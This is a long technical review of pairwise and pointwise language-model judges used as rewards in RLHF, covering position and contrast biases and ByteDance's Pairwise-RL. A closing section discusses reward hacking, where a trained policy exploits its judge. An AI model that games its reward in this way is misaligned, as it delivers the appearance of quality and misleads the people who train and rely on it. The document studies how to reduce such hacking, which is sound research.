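Eight responses need eight judgments and eight opposing responses, which also have to be generated. The choice of opponent mattered a great deal in their experiment on summarizing text, where a larger language model judged the trained policies. A policy trained against a fixed opponent, its own starting point, beat that opponent 94% of the time but lost to a policy trained by self-play 79% of the time, likely because wins against a fixed opponent become too easy to teach the policy much. The best results came from training against an opponent slightly closer to the starting point than the current policy was. The resulting policy beat the self-play policy 59% of the time, although the team had not tuned the methods individually.

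*A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) proves that a single policy can find the equilibrium by playing against itself. Each response's reward is its average result against the policy's own responses. For language models, *REBEL* (2024) describes this as sampling at least two responses to a prompt and rewarding each with its win rate. The all-pairs rule is therefore self-play with a small sample of opponents.

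The proof by Swamy and colleagues covers the average of all the policies during training, but the latest policy may keep circling the equilibrium without converging to it. This is one reason Munos and colleagues pull the opponent back toward the starting policy. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also finds a possible instability in plain self-play and adds a stabilizing step.

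The number of judgments for eight responses under the main rules is as follows:

| Rule | One order | Both orders |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise score | 8 | – |
| Anchor from outside the group | 8 | 16 |
| Random pivot (BRPO) | 7 | 14 |
| Knockout | 7 | 14 |
| Seeded knockout | 14 | 28 |
| All pairs, or self-play within the group | 28 | 56 |
| Self-play with one separate opponent each | 8 | 16 |

### When the judge is consistent

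Suppose a judge follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly, and three responses have scores of 2, 1 and 0. The middle response beats the top one 27% of the time and the bottom one 73% of the time, so its group win rate is 0.50. If we add a fourth response with a score of −1, the middle response beats it 88% of the time, and its win rate rises to 0.63, even though the response and the order of the original three haven't changed.

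| Score | Win rate among three | Win rate among four | Advantage among four, from scores | Advantage among four, from win rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 1.34 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| 0 | 0.19 | 0.37 | −0.45 | −0.48 |
| −1 | – | 0.15 | −1.34 | −1.33 |

The last two columns are almost identical. Under GRPO, the middle response's advantage is zero in the group of three whether the reward is a score or a win rate, and it rises by about the same amount when the weak response arrives. **With a consistent judge, GRPO makes a pointwise reward about as relative to the group as a win rate is.**

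But GRPO's normalization can't reorder the responses, because it subtracts the same mean from every reward and divides by the same positive number. Dr. GRPO, the variant that *Range-GRPO* (2026) builds on, only subtracts the mean, so it preserves the order too. Gao and colleagues explain that with pointwise rewards, the other responses' rewards don't depend on the one being updated, so subtracting their mean reduces noise without changing the expected update.

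Converting scores into wins and losses can change what a policy learns, because it discards the margins between scores. *Pref-GRPO* tested this by scoring images with a pointwise model, comparing the scores pair by pair, and using the resulting win rates as rewards. Training directly on the scores had pushed the images toward a dark style, and training on the win rates greatly reduced this drift. Both runs used the same pointwise model, so some of the benefit that researchers credit to pairwise judges may come from converting scores into win rates.

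Average scores and win rates can also favor different policies. Munos and colleagues give an example in which the Bradley–Terry model holds exactly. One policy gives a response scoring 0 two-thirds of the time and a response scoring 2.20 otherwise, for an average of 0.73. Another always gives a response scoring 0.69. The first has the higher average, but the second wins 50.5% of the time, because the chance of winning levels off as the gap in scores grows. If a policy could choose any response, both measures would favor always giving the one scoring 2.20. They can favor different policies when training penalizes the policy for moving away from its starting point.

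### When the judge's preferences form a cycle

Now take the judge that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each 70% of the time. Each anchor makes a different response the best one:

| Anchor | Reward for A | Reward for B | Reward for C | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.7 | C |
| B | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | A |
| C | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.5 | B |

A fixed anchor would steadily push the policy toward responses that beat that anchor, while a random pivot would push it in a different direction from one update to the next.

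If the judge reports probabilities, the all-pairs rule gives every response a win rate of 0.5, and the policy learns nothing from the prompt. If the judge instead names a single winner for each pair, then 63% of the time one response will win twice, another once and the third not at all. GRPO would treat that chance result as a full ranking, with advantages of 1.22, 0 and −1.22.

The makeup of the group can also reverse a ranking. If the group contains only A and B, A's win rate is 0.7 and B's is 0.3. If the group also contains two nearly identical copies of C, A's win rate falls to 0.43 and B's rises to 0.57. Pointwise scores cannot produce this reversal, with or without GRPO's normalization.

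With self-play, the stable policy for the cycle is to give each response a third of the time, against which any rival policy wins exactly half its comparisons. Swamy and colleagues tested a similar case with three simulated populations whose combined preferences formed a cycle over three options. Their method learned the right mixture almost exactly, while training with a reward model typically produced a policy that favored a single option.

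Munos and colleagues argue that a mixture serves a divided population better. In their example, a tiny change in the size of each group switches which response maximizes reward, but barely changes the mixture. The argument is strongest when the cycle reflects real disagreement. If the cycle comes from the judge's mistakes and only one of the three responses is correct, an equal mixture gives users a wrong answer two-thirds of the time.

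### What judging in both orders fixes

Jia and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the higher score to whichever response came first about 60% of the time, an average position effect of 0.2. The harm this does depends on the rule for turning comparisons into rewards. If every response is compared with the same anchor and always comes first, a uniform position effect raises all the rewards equally, and subtracting the group mean removes it. If the judge compares each pair in a group only once, the effect favors responses that come first more often. A response that came first in all seven of its comparisons would gain about ten percentage points.

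Averaging over both orders removes the position effect under any of these rules. Zhang and colleagues do this by adding the scores from the two orders, which doubles the number of judge calls.

Contrast effects remain after averaging over both orders, and the 70% cycle was already such an average. Comparing a response with several others can dilute a contrast effect specific to one pair, but not a reweighting effect, which appears whenever the judge sees two responses together.

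Some judges read more than two responses at once. *RewardAnything* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trained a judge that scores and ranks a whole group in a single call. For eight responses, this takes far less compute than judging all 28 pairs. But the judge then sees each response alongside seven others, and the eight can appear in 40,320 orders, too many to average over.

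## The same judge asked both ways: tests with irrelevant features

Averaging over both orders doesn't remove contrast effects, so anyone who uses a pairwise judge as a reward needs to know how large they are. One way to find out is to have the same language model judge the same responses singly and in pairs, then change an irrelevant feature of a response. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) did this with four models. They were looking for what they call distracted evaluation, where a judge told to apply one criterion changes its verdict because of an unrelated feature.

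### Assertive, wordy and flattering rewrites

The judges were open-weight models with 3 billion to 72 billion parameters, and none had been specially trained to judge. In the pointwise setup, a judge rated one response from 1 to 7. The score was the average rating weighted by the judge's probabilities, so a 60% probability of a 6 and a 40% probability of a 5 gave 5.6. In the pairwise setup, the judge read two responses and answered A, B or C, where C meant a tie. Tripathi and colleagues ran every pair in both orders and combined the results, so a simple position effect can't explain what they found.

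Their first test used MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions with answers from six chatbots of 2023. They recorded which of two answers the judge preferred, then had OpenAI's o3-mini rewrite the losing answer to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering. They told it to change only the tone and leave any mistakes in place. For example, one answer wrongly calculated that 15 people had boarded a bus at the terminal (the correct number is 38), and the assertive version reads, "It is indisputable that 15 people boarded the bus at the terminal."

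If the judge now preferred the rewritten answer, that counted as a flip. The table gives the flip rates, with pointwise first and pairwise second:

| Judge | Assertive | Wordy | Flattering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9.5% / 33.3% | 8.0% / 31.0% | 10.5% / 34.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.0% / 42.5% | 12.0% / 39.0% | 7.5% / 32.0% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 11.0% / 41.0% | 9.0% / 35.5% | 10.5% / 37.5% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 8.5% / 25.5% | 8.0% / 35.2% | 10.2% / 36.0% |
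| Average | 9.0% / 35.5% | 9.3% / 35.2% | 9.7% / 34.9% |

Pairwise verdicts flipped about 35% of the time and pointwise ones about 9%. Larger judges did no better overall, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama flipped its pairwise verdicts more often than the 3-billion-parameter one.

The second test used responses designed to be equal in quality. Tripathi and colleagues wrote 400 prompts, each with a question and three formatting rules, such as using bullet points or including certain keywords. GPT-4 wrote responses that followed all three rules, along with assertive, wordy and flattering versions that also followed them. String checks verified the formatting. The researchers told the judges to consider only the formatting, so the right verdict was always a tie.

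| Judge | Pointwise ties | Pairwise ties |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 84.6% | 2.4% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 86.5% | 6.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.2% | 3.2% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 88.0% | 7.3% |

These judges tended to prefer the modified versions. The larger ones favored assertiveness most, and the smaller ones often favored wordiness. A low tie rate alone wouldn't establish bias, because a judge could avoid ties by picking winners at random.

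Tripathi and colleagues then compared responses that followed all three rules with responses deliberately made to break one, two or three of them. When the tone was unchanged, both methods usually identified the better response, especially when it was much better. Making the rule-breaking response assertive as well sharply reduced pairwise accuracy if that response broke one or two rules, but hardly changed pointwise accuracy.

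They also tried to manipulate a leaderboard. They ranked the six MT-Bench chatbots by Elo rating, made the answers of the three lowest-ranked more assertive, and ranked all six again. Those three, GPT-3.5, Alpaca-13B and LLaMA-13B, climbed considerably under pairwise judging but moved less when the ratings came from pointwise scores.

### The insensitivity objection

A judge can have a low flip rate because irrelevant features don't affect it, or because it barely distinguishes between responses at all. A judge that gave every response a 6 would never flip, but its scores would be useless. The flip rates of 35% for pairwise judging and 9% for pointwise scoring therefore don't by themselves show that pairwise judging is about four times as biased.

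Simple compression of the pointwise scores can't explain the gap. Suppose the preferred answer leads by g points on the judge's scale and the rewrite adds d points to the other answer. The verdict flips if d is greater than g. If every difference were a tenth as large, d and g would shrink together and the same verdicts would flip.

Rounding scores to whole numbers could hide a change in which answer the judge prefers. Suppose two answers score 5.3 and 5.1, and rewriting the second raises its score by 0.3. The second answer now leads by 5.4 to 5.3. On a whole-number scale, all of these scores round to 5, so the judge reports a tie both before and after the rewrite.

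Weighting the ratings by probability should prevent most rounding, but it has little effect if the judge puts nearly all its probability on one rating. Weighted averages would rarely match exactly, so the tie rates of 85–93% presumably come from whole-number or rounded scores. A pairwise judge with a 51% preference picks a winner, while a pointwise judge with an equally weak preference may give both responses the same score. The two columns of tie rates therefore don't measure bias on a common scale.

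The experiment's best answer to the objection is the test with broken rules. Pointwise scores usually separated a response that broke one rule from one that broke none, with or without the assertive tone, so the judges were sensitive to some differences. However, a broken formatting rule is a clear defect, and the prompt included an instruction to check for it. The judges might catch such defects and still miss subtler differences between two open-ended answers.

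The MT-Bench test has no comparable check, which would need a second set of rewrites that really improved the losing answers. If those rewrites flipped 80% of pairwise verdicts and 20% of pointwise ones, irrelevant features would affect the two methods about equally, relative to their sensitivity to real improvements. The leaderboard test gives some reason to suspect that pointwise scoring is less sensitive to quality, since Tripathi and colleagues list GPT-4, the strongest of the six chatbots, among those ranked low under that method.

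*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) provides better evidence that pointwise scores can hide real differences. GPT-5 scored responses to chatbot prompts from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 distinct values. On 7,000 pairs, its pointwise scores tied 59.8% of the time and its pairwise verdicts 3.9%. In 3,662 of these pairs, the pointwise scores tied even though a stored reference score favored one response. The pairwise judge named a winner in 97.9% of those cases, with 78.5% accuracy. If it had been guessing, or responding only to irrelevant features, its accuracy should have been near 50%.

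The reference scores are only a proxy for quality and may reflect some of the judge's biases. In a different test, the task was to pick the best of four responses. Pairwise judging, which compared every pair, did worse than pointwise scoring when Landesberg accounted for the tokens each method used.

In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) studied how consistently judges tell AI systems apart. With unlimited prompts, a single judge's pairwise verdicts would have a reliability of 0.986, where 1 means that judges never disagree about which systems are better. For pointwise scores on a general 0–5 scale, the figure ranged from 0.80 to 0.93 across four sets of prompts, even when only current judges were included. This supports the view that pointwise scores lose information, but reliable judges can still be inaccurate, for example if they all favor an assertive tone.

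### Small score gaps

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, argues the opposite, that pairwise verdicts create differences where none exist. The experiment is small, with 29 tasks and two judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini. Each judge compared the same two responses 50 times in random order and also scored each response 50 times from 1 to 10. The flip rate here is the share of the 50 verdicts that differed from the most common one.

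| | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Average flip rate | 13.3% | 13.9% |
| Highest flip rate on one task | 46% | 56% |
| Tasks with no flips | 8 of 29 | 10 of 29 |
| Average flip rate at temperature zero | 2.8% | 7.9% |
| Average gap in pointwise scores | 0.19 | 0.36 |

A flip rate can exceed 50% because the judges could also call a tie. Yagubyan calls the combination of decisive verdicts and tiny score gaps a paradox, and concludes that pairwise judging amplifies weak or nonexistent differences.

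The results don't support such a strong conclusion. The responses came from GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o, and Yagubyan chose closely matched pairs. Both sets averaged over 9 out of 10, which left little room for a gap. A single score typically varied by about 0.6 points from one run to the next, so the difference between two averages of 50 scores has a standard error of about 0.12. If the responses were equally good, chance alone would produce an average gap of about 0.10. The observed gaps of 0.19 and 0.36 are larger, which suggests that the judges did see differences between many of the responses, even when scoring them separately.

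Yagubyan's significance test instead checks whether one model's responses scored higher than the other's over all the tasks combined, and they didn't. Each model could still be better on about half of the tasks.

The experiment therefore fits the insensitivity objection fairly well. A difference of 0.36 points is clear after 50 scores per response but easily lost when comparing just two scores, where the noise is about 0.85 points. The experiment has no correct answers to check against, so it can't show whether the pairwise verdicts were right. Its result on position effects is also hard to use, because "A" refers both to the response shown first and to GPT-4o-mini's response.

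### Pairs designed to mislead

An older experiment better tests whether pointwise judging is more resistant to distraction. In *The Comparative Trap*, Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024) used 319 response pairs from LLMBar, a benchmark in which one response follows the instruction and the other only looks better. For instance, one prompt asks for an example of artificial intelligence. One response describes a robotic vacuum cleaner, and the other lists many applications in several industries. The first is better because the prompt asked for one example.

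They also tested ordinary pairs from MT-Bench and from the chat section of RewardBench. The table shows how often each judge agreed with the human label, again with pointwise first and pairwise second:

| Judge | LLMBar (misleading) | MT-Bench | RewardBench chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52.4% / 36.1% | 51.6% / 60.7% | 75.7% / 88.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.1% / 68.0% | 61.7% / 67.2% | 91.9% / 96.1% |
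| GPT-4 | 82.8% / 77.7% | 54.6% / 67.9% | 88.6% / 95.8% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% / 85.9% | 52.3% / 69.4% | 90.2% / 93.9% |

Pointwise judging did better on the misleading pairs and worse on the ordinary ones. Whole-number scores probably hurt it on MT-Bench. On the other two benchmarks, Jeong and colleagues weighted the scores by probability, so rounding is less likely to explain the results there.

Insensitivity pushes a judge's accuracy toward 50%, the result of guessing. That could explain GPT-3.5 Turbo's results on LLMBar, where pairwise judging was worse than guessing and pointwise judging was about equal to it. It can't explain GPT-4o-mini's results. That judge was right 68% of the time in pairwise judging, and insensitivity would have lowered that score, but pointwise judging raised it to 78%, or 32 more correct answers out of 319. GPT-4 gained 16 correct answers. For these two judges, pointwise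 scoring did reduce distraction. GPT-4o gained only six, which could easily be chance, so the effect may be smaller in stronger models.

To study how pairwise judges go wrong, Jeong and colleagues also had a judge explain its reasoning before giving a verdict, then read 100 explanations that led to a wrong verdict. In 64 of them, the judge correctly described what was wrong with the worse response but chose it anyway. This suggests that the judge detected the flaw but gave it too little weight.

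The proposed remedy, PrePair, has the judge analyze each response without seeing the other, then compare the two using both analyses. This raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on LLMBar from 68.0% to 78.1%, the same as with pointwise scoring. When the judge analyzed each response separately but could see both, accuracy rose only to 68.7%. The only intended difference between the two versions is whether the judge could see the other response during the analysis, so this is good evidence that reading the responses together caused the errors. With GPT-4o, both versions scored 86.2%.

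### Whether the rewrites were improvements

A second objection to Tripathi and colleagues' result is that a more polite or confident answer might be better, in which case a judge that switches to it has made no mistake. Some of the MT-Bench answers came from weak models such as LLaMA-13B, and o3-mini might well have made them clearer while changing their tone.

The formatting test avoids this objection. Flattery may make a response more pleasant to read, but it doesn't make the response follow the formatting rules any better, and the judges had only those rules to assess. The MT-Bench test relies only on the instruction to o3-mini to preserve the content. A neutral rewrite by the same model would have been a useful control. If neutral rewrites also flipped, say, 20% of pairwise verdicts, assertiveness would account for much less of the 35%.

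The two objections reinforce each other on MT-Bench. If the rewrites improved the answers, a good judge should often switch, and the pointwise judges' 9% switch rate would count against them. The formatting test is therefore much stronger evidence of distraction, even though the paper's abstract reports the MT-Bench figures instead.

Human verdicts can also help separate a reasonable preference from a bias. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) reports that pairwise judges chose the longer response 64.9% of the time, while people chose it 60.2% of the time on the same comparisons. By this measure, people share most of the judges' preference for length. For verdicts on overall quality, judges and people hardly differed when the two responses were similar in length, but when one was at least twice as long, judges chose it nine percentage points more often than people did.

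Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, found even less evidence of a bias toward length. Across 21 pairwise judges on MT-Bench, the correlation between a response's extra length and its chance of winning was at most about 0.01. That is surprisingly low, since even an unbiased judge would show some correlation if better answers tended to be longer. We can also infer little from it about assertiveness or flattery.

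### Which contrast effect this is

The formatting test with broken rules looks like a reweighting effect, in which the presence of any second response changes how much each feature counts. The compliant response usually came out ahead when the two were scored separately, but the assertive one won much more often when they were compared side by side. Hsee's dictionary experiment showed the same kind of reversal, and his explanation may apply here too. A judge can check whether a response uses bullet points without seeing another response, but it may have no clear standard for assertiveness until it sees a second one.

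Comparison can make a feature easier to evaluate, but this only helps if the feature is relevant. In Hsee's experiment, comparison drew attention to the number of entries, which was useful, but here it drew attention to a feature the judge had been told to ignore.

The flips aren't evidence of a pair-specific contrast effect. If an assertive tone adds the same amount to a response's log-odds against every other response, one score per response still fits all the verdicts. To detect a pair-specific effect, Tripathi and colleagues would have had to compare the same assertive response with several others.

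Their appendix comes closer, although it uses different judges and no rewrites. On UltraFeedback, a dataset with several responses to each prompt, they looked for cases where a judge preferred A to B and B to C, but not A to C. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model did this in 10.8% of samples and the 70-billion-parameter model in 7.6%. Random verdicts without ties would produce cycles 25% of the time.

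The size of the remainder c is hard to estimate from these rates, because a judge with consistent underlying scores can produce a cycle by chance when the responses are close. The rates do show that sometimes no single ranking fits all of these judges' verdicts.

In a second appendix test, Tripathi and colleagues had the same models rank three responses, A, B and C, at once. They replaced C with another response, D, and checked whether the order of A and B reversed.

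| Judge | Reversals with C or D shown last | Reversals with C or D shown first |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 10.5% | 17.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.1% | 13.5% |

A and B stayed in the same slots, so a position effect alone can't explain the reversals. The judge's comparison of A and B apparently depended on the third response, and more so when that response came first. Some reversals could still be random variation, which repeating the test with the same three responses would have revealed. This matters for judges that score a whole group in one call, because replacing one response could change the rewards of all the others.

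### How large position effects are

Tripathi and colleagues left out GPT models partly because of their strong position effects. Norman and colleagues measured how often more recent judges changed their verdict when the two responses swapped places. They used MT-Bench and JudgeBench, which has harder questions with objectively correct answers, and switched off or limited the models' built-in reasoning. The models had no special training to be consistent judges.

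| Judge | Changed verdicts, MT-Bench | Changed verdicts, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.5% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8.8% | 18.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.4% | 10.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 12.7% | 38.0% |
| Average of 17 judges | 9.9% | 17.3% |

The best judges were nearly unaffected by order on both benchmarks. Others became much less stable on the harder questions, where they may have had little besides order to base a verdict on. A judge's overall preference for one slot can understate the effect of order, because opposite errors cancel. Kimi K2.5 favored neither slot by more than half a percentage point on MT-Bench, but Norman and colleagues found that it changed 9.5% of its verdicts when the order changed.

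*PRIMEAPE* tested 12 judges in several languages and found worse consistency on average, with only 64.8% of verdicts staying the same when the responses were swapped. The judges picked whichever response came first 15.0% of the time and whichever came second 4.2% of the time. The remaining changes presumably involved ties.

The direction of the effect also varies. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 compared summaries of news articles in both orders. It picked the second summary both times in 794 cases and the first both times in only one. On MT-Bench, Norman and colleagues found that the same model's first-slot win rate was about four points away from 50%. Developers therefore can't assume that a judge's position effect on one task will be the same on another.

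Anand compared 12 systems with a fixed baseline and found that a system won 8.6 percentage points more often, on average, when its response came first. This position effect varied between systems, with a standard deviation of 7.3 points and a maximum of 25. In training against a fixed anchor, subtracting the group mean removes only the part of the effect that all responses share. If the effect varies within a group as it did between these systems, some of it would remain in the advantages, and developers would need to run the judge in both orders.

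## ByteDance's Pairwise-RL: training against a fixed comparison response

The judges in those tests had no special training for the job, but developers can train a pairwise judge to give the same verdict whichever response comes first. A team at ByteDance did this for a system called Pairwise-RL. *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF* (Xu, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) describes the judge and a 70-billion-parameter policy trained with it. The policy was rewarded for producing responses that the judge preferred to a fixed comparison response, or anchor, for each prompt.

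The team had two complaints about scalar reward models. First, the models' scores are hard to compare across prompts, because the Bradley–Terry loss only compares responses to the same prompt. An excellent answer to one question and a mediocre answer to another could both score 3. Second, a scalar model starts out as a language model, but its reward head replaces the part that predicts words.

### A judge that answers yes or no

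The Pairwise-RL judge keeps the language model's word predictions. It reads a prompt, two responses and a question about whether one is better than the other, and its verdict is the probability it gives to "yes" or "no". Xu and colleagues call it generative, but it writes no reasoning, so it belongs with the pairwise classifiers. They trained it on 261,760 human comparisons.

They took two steps against position effects. They put both orders of every pair in the same training batch, so favoring one slot could not reduce the loss. They also added a penalty for inconsistent verdicts:

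penalty = [p("yes" to "is a better than b?") − p("no" to "is b better than a?")]²

In the earlier notation, the first probability is J(a, b) and the second is 1 − J(b, a). Their difference is J(a, b) + J(b, a) − 1, so the penalty is the square of the position effect.

A judge that picks the better response 80% of the time from the first slot and 60% from the second would incur a penalty of 0.04. Xu and colleagues multiplied the penalty by 0.1, which adds 0.004 to an average loss of about 0.37 from the labels. They kept the weight small to preserve some difference between the two positions. Training on both orders therefore probably accounts for most of the reduction in position bias. They report no test that separates the two steps, and neither step removes the remainder c.

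### Accuracy against a scalar model

The team compared the judge with a scalar model on three sets of human preferences: one from ByteDance's own data, one with unfamiliar prompts from outside, and RewardBench.

| Test set | Pairwise, first order | Pairwise, second order | Pairwise, average of both | Scalar model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-house | 68.3% | 68.4% | 69.5% | 65.8% |
| Unfamiliar prompts | 74.4% | 70.5% | 74.4% | 70.9% |
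| RewardBench | 89.5% | 90.2% | 91.0% | comparable |

On the in-house data, the pairwise judge beat the scalar model by 3.7 points. It led by about 2.5 points when it saw each pair in a single order, and averaging its verdicts from both orders added the rest. On unfamiliar prompts, its accuracy still depended on the order of the responses, even though it had been trained on both orders. It did slightly worse than the scalar model in the weaker order, and averaging only brought it back to the level of the stronger order.

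The pairwise model's lead may not come entirely from reading the responses together, because it also predicted a word, as it had learned to do in pretraining, while the pointwise model used a new reward head. A pointwise judge that answered "yes" or "no" about a single response would have helped separate these two differences.

### The reward and the policy

Xu and colleagues used the fixed-anchor rule to train the policy. The reward for response a was P(a, z), its chance of beating the prompt's anchor z, averaged over both orders. A response identical to the anchor earns exactly 0.5, because averaging cancels any preference for one slot. The paper calls the anchor the "ground truth," which is misleading because a scalar reward model chose it from several responses sampled from the policy's starting model. The pairwise system therefore still depends on a scalar model. Human-written anchors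 would have been better in principle, but they were too expensive for a large set of prompts. Anchors from the starting model also resemble the policy's responses, which the team expected to make the judge more reliable.

The team trained the policy with PPO. Because the reward depends on the anchor, they gave the anchor as input to PPO's value network, which predicts the reward, but not to the policy.

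They compared the resulting policy with one trained by ordinary PPO on a scalar reward. On ByteDance's internal tests, the overall score rose from 50.9 to 52.3. The largest gains were in basic language tasks (3.0 points), long texts (2.5) and reasoning (2.4), while science and math slipped by 0.4. The results on public benchmarks were more mixed:

| Benchmark | Scalar reward | Pairwise-RL | Change |
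|---|---|---|---|
| KOR-Bench (reasoning from unfamiliar rules) | 50.2 | 54.2 | +4.0 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 52.1 | 55.1 | +3.0 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 84.3 | 86.7 | +2.4 |
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) | 74.1 | 74.9 | +0.8 |
| MATH | 82.5 | 82.9 | +0.4 |
| C-Eval (exams in Chinese) | 88.3 | 88.4 | +0.1 |
| BBH (varied reasoning) | 90.5 | 90.0 | −0.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 47.4 | 45.9 | −1.5 |

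The average gain across these eight benchmarks is 1.1 points. Xu and colleagues report one score per method and no error bars, which is a serious limitation for differences this small. *Seed1.5-Thinking* (2025), ByteDance's report on a reasoning model, reports that two reinforcement learning runs can differ by as much as 10 points, though that figure is for models that reason at length and the variation may be smaller here. Most of the scores moved in the same direction, but they all come from the same two policies, so one lucky run could have raised several scores together.

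### How the anchor changed the result

The team then trained a smaller policy against anchors of different quality. They sampled up to 50 responses per prompt and used the one the scalar model scored highest as the anchor. In one case, they instead used the lowest-scoring of five responses.

| Anchor | Reasoning | Math | Coding | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst of 5 | 40.6 | 36.2 | 16.6 | 40.1 |
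| One random sample | 37.4 | 34.5 | 18.6 | 39.2 |
| Best of 5 | 41.0 | 37.0 | 16.6 | 40.7 |
| Best of 10 | 40.3 | 36.7 | 15.9 | 41.1 |
| Best of 15 | 42.9 | 37.2 | 16.7 | 41.4 |
| Best of 30 | 43.3 | 37.3 | 17.3 | 41.7 |
| Best of 40 | 40.4 | 37.7 | 16.1 | 41.3 |
| Best of 50 | 39.9 | 38.2 | 16.7 | 41.2 |

The gap between a random anchor and the best of 30 was 2.5 points, larger than the 1.4-point gain from Pairwise-RL in the main internal test. The two experiments used different models and test sets, but the choice of anchor clearly made a substantial difference.

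Xu and colleagues say a good anchor helps because it leaves room for improvement. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, if the policy's responses score 0, they have a 27% chance of beating an anchor that scores 1. Improving them to 1 raises that chance to 50%, and improving them to 2 raises it to 73%. Against a weaker anchor that scores −1, the same two improvements earn less reward, because they raise the chance only from 73% to 88% and then to 95%.

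This doesn't explain why the worst of five beat a random sample. The team attributes the advantage to stability. A random sample may be excellent for one prompt and poor for the next, so a reward of 0.7 means something different each time, while the worst of five is more consistently weak. Statistics support part of this explanation. If the scores of a model's samples follow a normal curve, the score of the worst of five varies about two-thirds as much as the score of a single sample. However, the advantage was 0.9 points in a single run, and the policy trained against random anchors scored highest of all in coding.

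Xu and colleagues also directly measured quality, as the win rate of an ordinary sample from the starting model against the anchor, and stability, as the variance of the anchors' win rates across prompts. The final policy did worse as either measure got worse. But picking the best of more samples should improve both measures at once, so we can't tell from most of these runs which one matters more.

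They attribute the decline after 30 to errors by the scalar model. The more samples it scores, the more likely it is that the top-scoring one has been scored too high. This is plausible, but the decline is only half a point, and math scores kept rising up to the best of 50. The evidence that a selected anchor beats a random one is stronger than the evidence that 30 is the best number of samples.

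The anchor affects the size of the rewards even with a perfectly consistent judge, so an effect of the anchor on the final policy doesn't show that the judge's verdicts were context dependent. A scalar model with the same anchor would be just as sensitive to it.

A single anchor may also limit what a pairwise judge can contribute. *RRC* compares several rewards using judges trained on the same preference labels and an 8-billion-parameter policy trained with GRPO. The win rates below are from AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of open-ended questions:

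| Reward | 3B judges | 8B judges |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar score | 30.5% | 33.2% |
| Probability of beating one reference | 31.4% | 35.8% |
| The same, without written reasoning | 32.4% | 35.1% |
| Number of wins over several anchors | 35.8% | 39.4% |

The method in the third row is closest to Pairwise-RL, and it beat the scalar score by 1.9 points at both sizes. Counting wins over several anchors added another three or four points, but that version also differed in other ways. Its judge wrote out its reasoning, and its anchors came from a fixed policy, whereas the single reference came from the current policy and changed during training. In a separate test, 8 or 16 anchors gave most of the benefit, and 256 gave no more.

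### What a pointwise copy of the judge lost

Letting the value network read the anchor has a drawback. The network then predicts the reward from information that the policy doesn't have when it chooses its next word. Xu and colleagues therefore tried a version in which the value network read only the prompt and the response. To give it a suitable target, they trained a scalar model to copy the pairwise judge, a process called distillation. With s as the copy's score, the loss was:

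distillation loss = [P(a, z) − (s(a) − s(z))]²

The copy supplied the target for the value network, while the policy still received its reward from the pairwise judge. The smaller policy scored as follows:

| Skill | Value network reads the anchor | Value network trained from the pointwise copy |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 39.5 | 36.8 |
| Math | 36.4 | 34.0 |
| Coding | 18.9 | 15.8 |
| Knowledge | 58.6 | 55.7 |
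| Language | 59.5 | 57.2 |
| Following instructions | 38.0 | 38.4 |

Five of the six scores fell, by between 2.3 and 3.1 points. Xu and colleagues conclude that distillation lost information because the pairwise judge can compare two responses directly, while the copy has to score each one without the other. This is the paper's most direct claim about the value of context, but they report only how well the policy did afterwards, not how closely the copy matched the judge. The value network also lost access to the anchor in the same experiment, which could have hurt its predictions even with a perfect copy.

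The loss function also has a problem, because no scalar model can match the judge's probability when a response is identical to the anchor. That probability is 0.5, but the difference between the copy's scores is zero. More generally, the probabilities that a beats z and that z beats a add up to one, while the two score differences add up to zero. The copy could compensate by scoring the policy's responses half a point higher than the anchors, but it would have to tell them apart, which is hard because both come from closely related models. Applying the Bradley–Terry formula to the score difference would have avoided the problem. Some of the drop in performance may therefore come from the loss function rather than the missing comparison.

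The experiment could reveal only so much about context independence, because each prompt has a single anchor. The comparisons therefore contain no loops, and one score per response can reproduce all of the judge's verdicts, so a cycle in the judge's preferences can't explain why the copy failed. If context did matter, it did so by providing evidence, since a judge that sees the anchor may notice a mistake in the other response that a pointwise model would miss.

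### Does the design reduce reward hacking?

Xu and colleagues say that Pairwise-RL greatly reduced reward hacking, and they credit this for the gains in reasoning. They say the policy could move far from its starting point without exploiting the judge, so they could set a penalty of only 0.001 for drifting from it. They don't show how the reward and an independent measure of quality changed during training, which is the comparison *Learning to summarize from human feedback* used to expose reward hacking.

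ByteDance's main argument is that the reward saturates. It is a probability and can't exceed one, so a response that already clearly beats the anchor has little more to gain. If a trick raises a response's score by one point, the reward rises from 0.50 to 0.73 when the response was level with the anchor, but only from 0.993 to 0.998 when it was already five points ahead. Training then concentrates on prompts where the policy doesn't yet clearly beat the anchor.

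The appendix adds a bound on how far one update can move the policy. For a simple gradient step, the change, measured as KL divergence, is approximately at most

½ × (step size)² × (average squared advantage) × (trace of F)²

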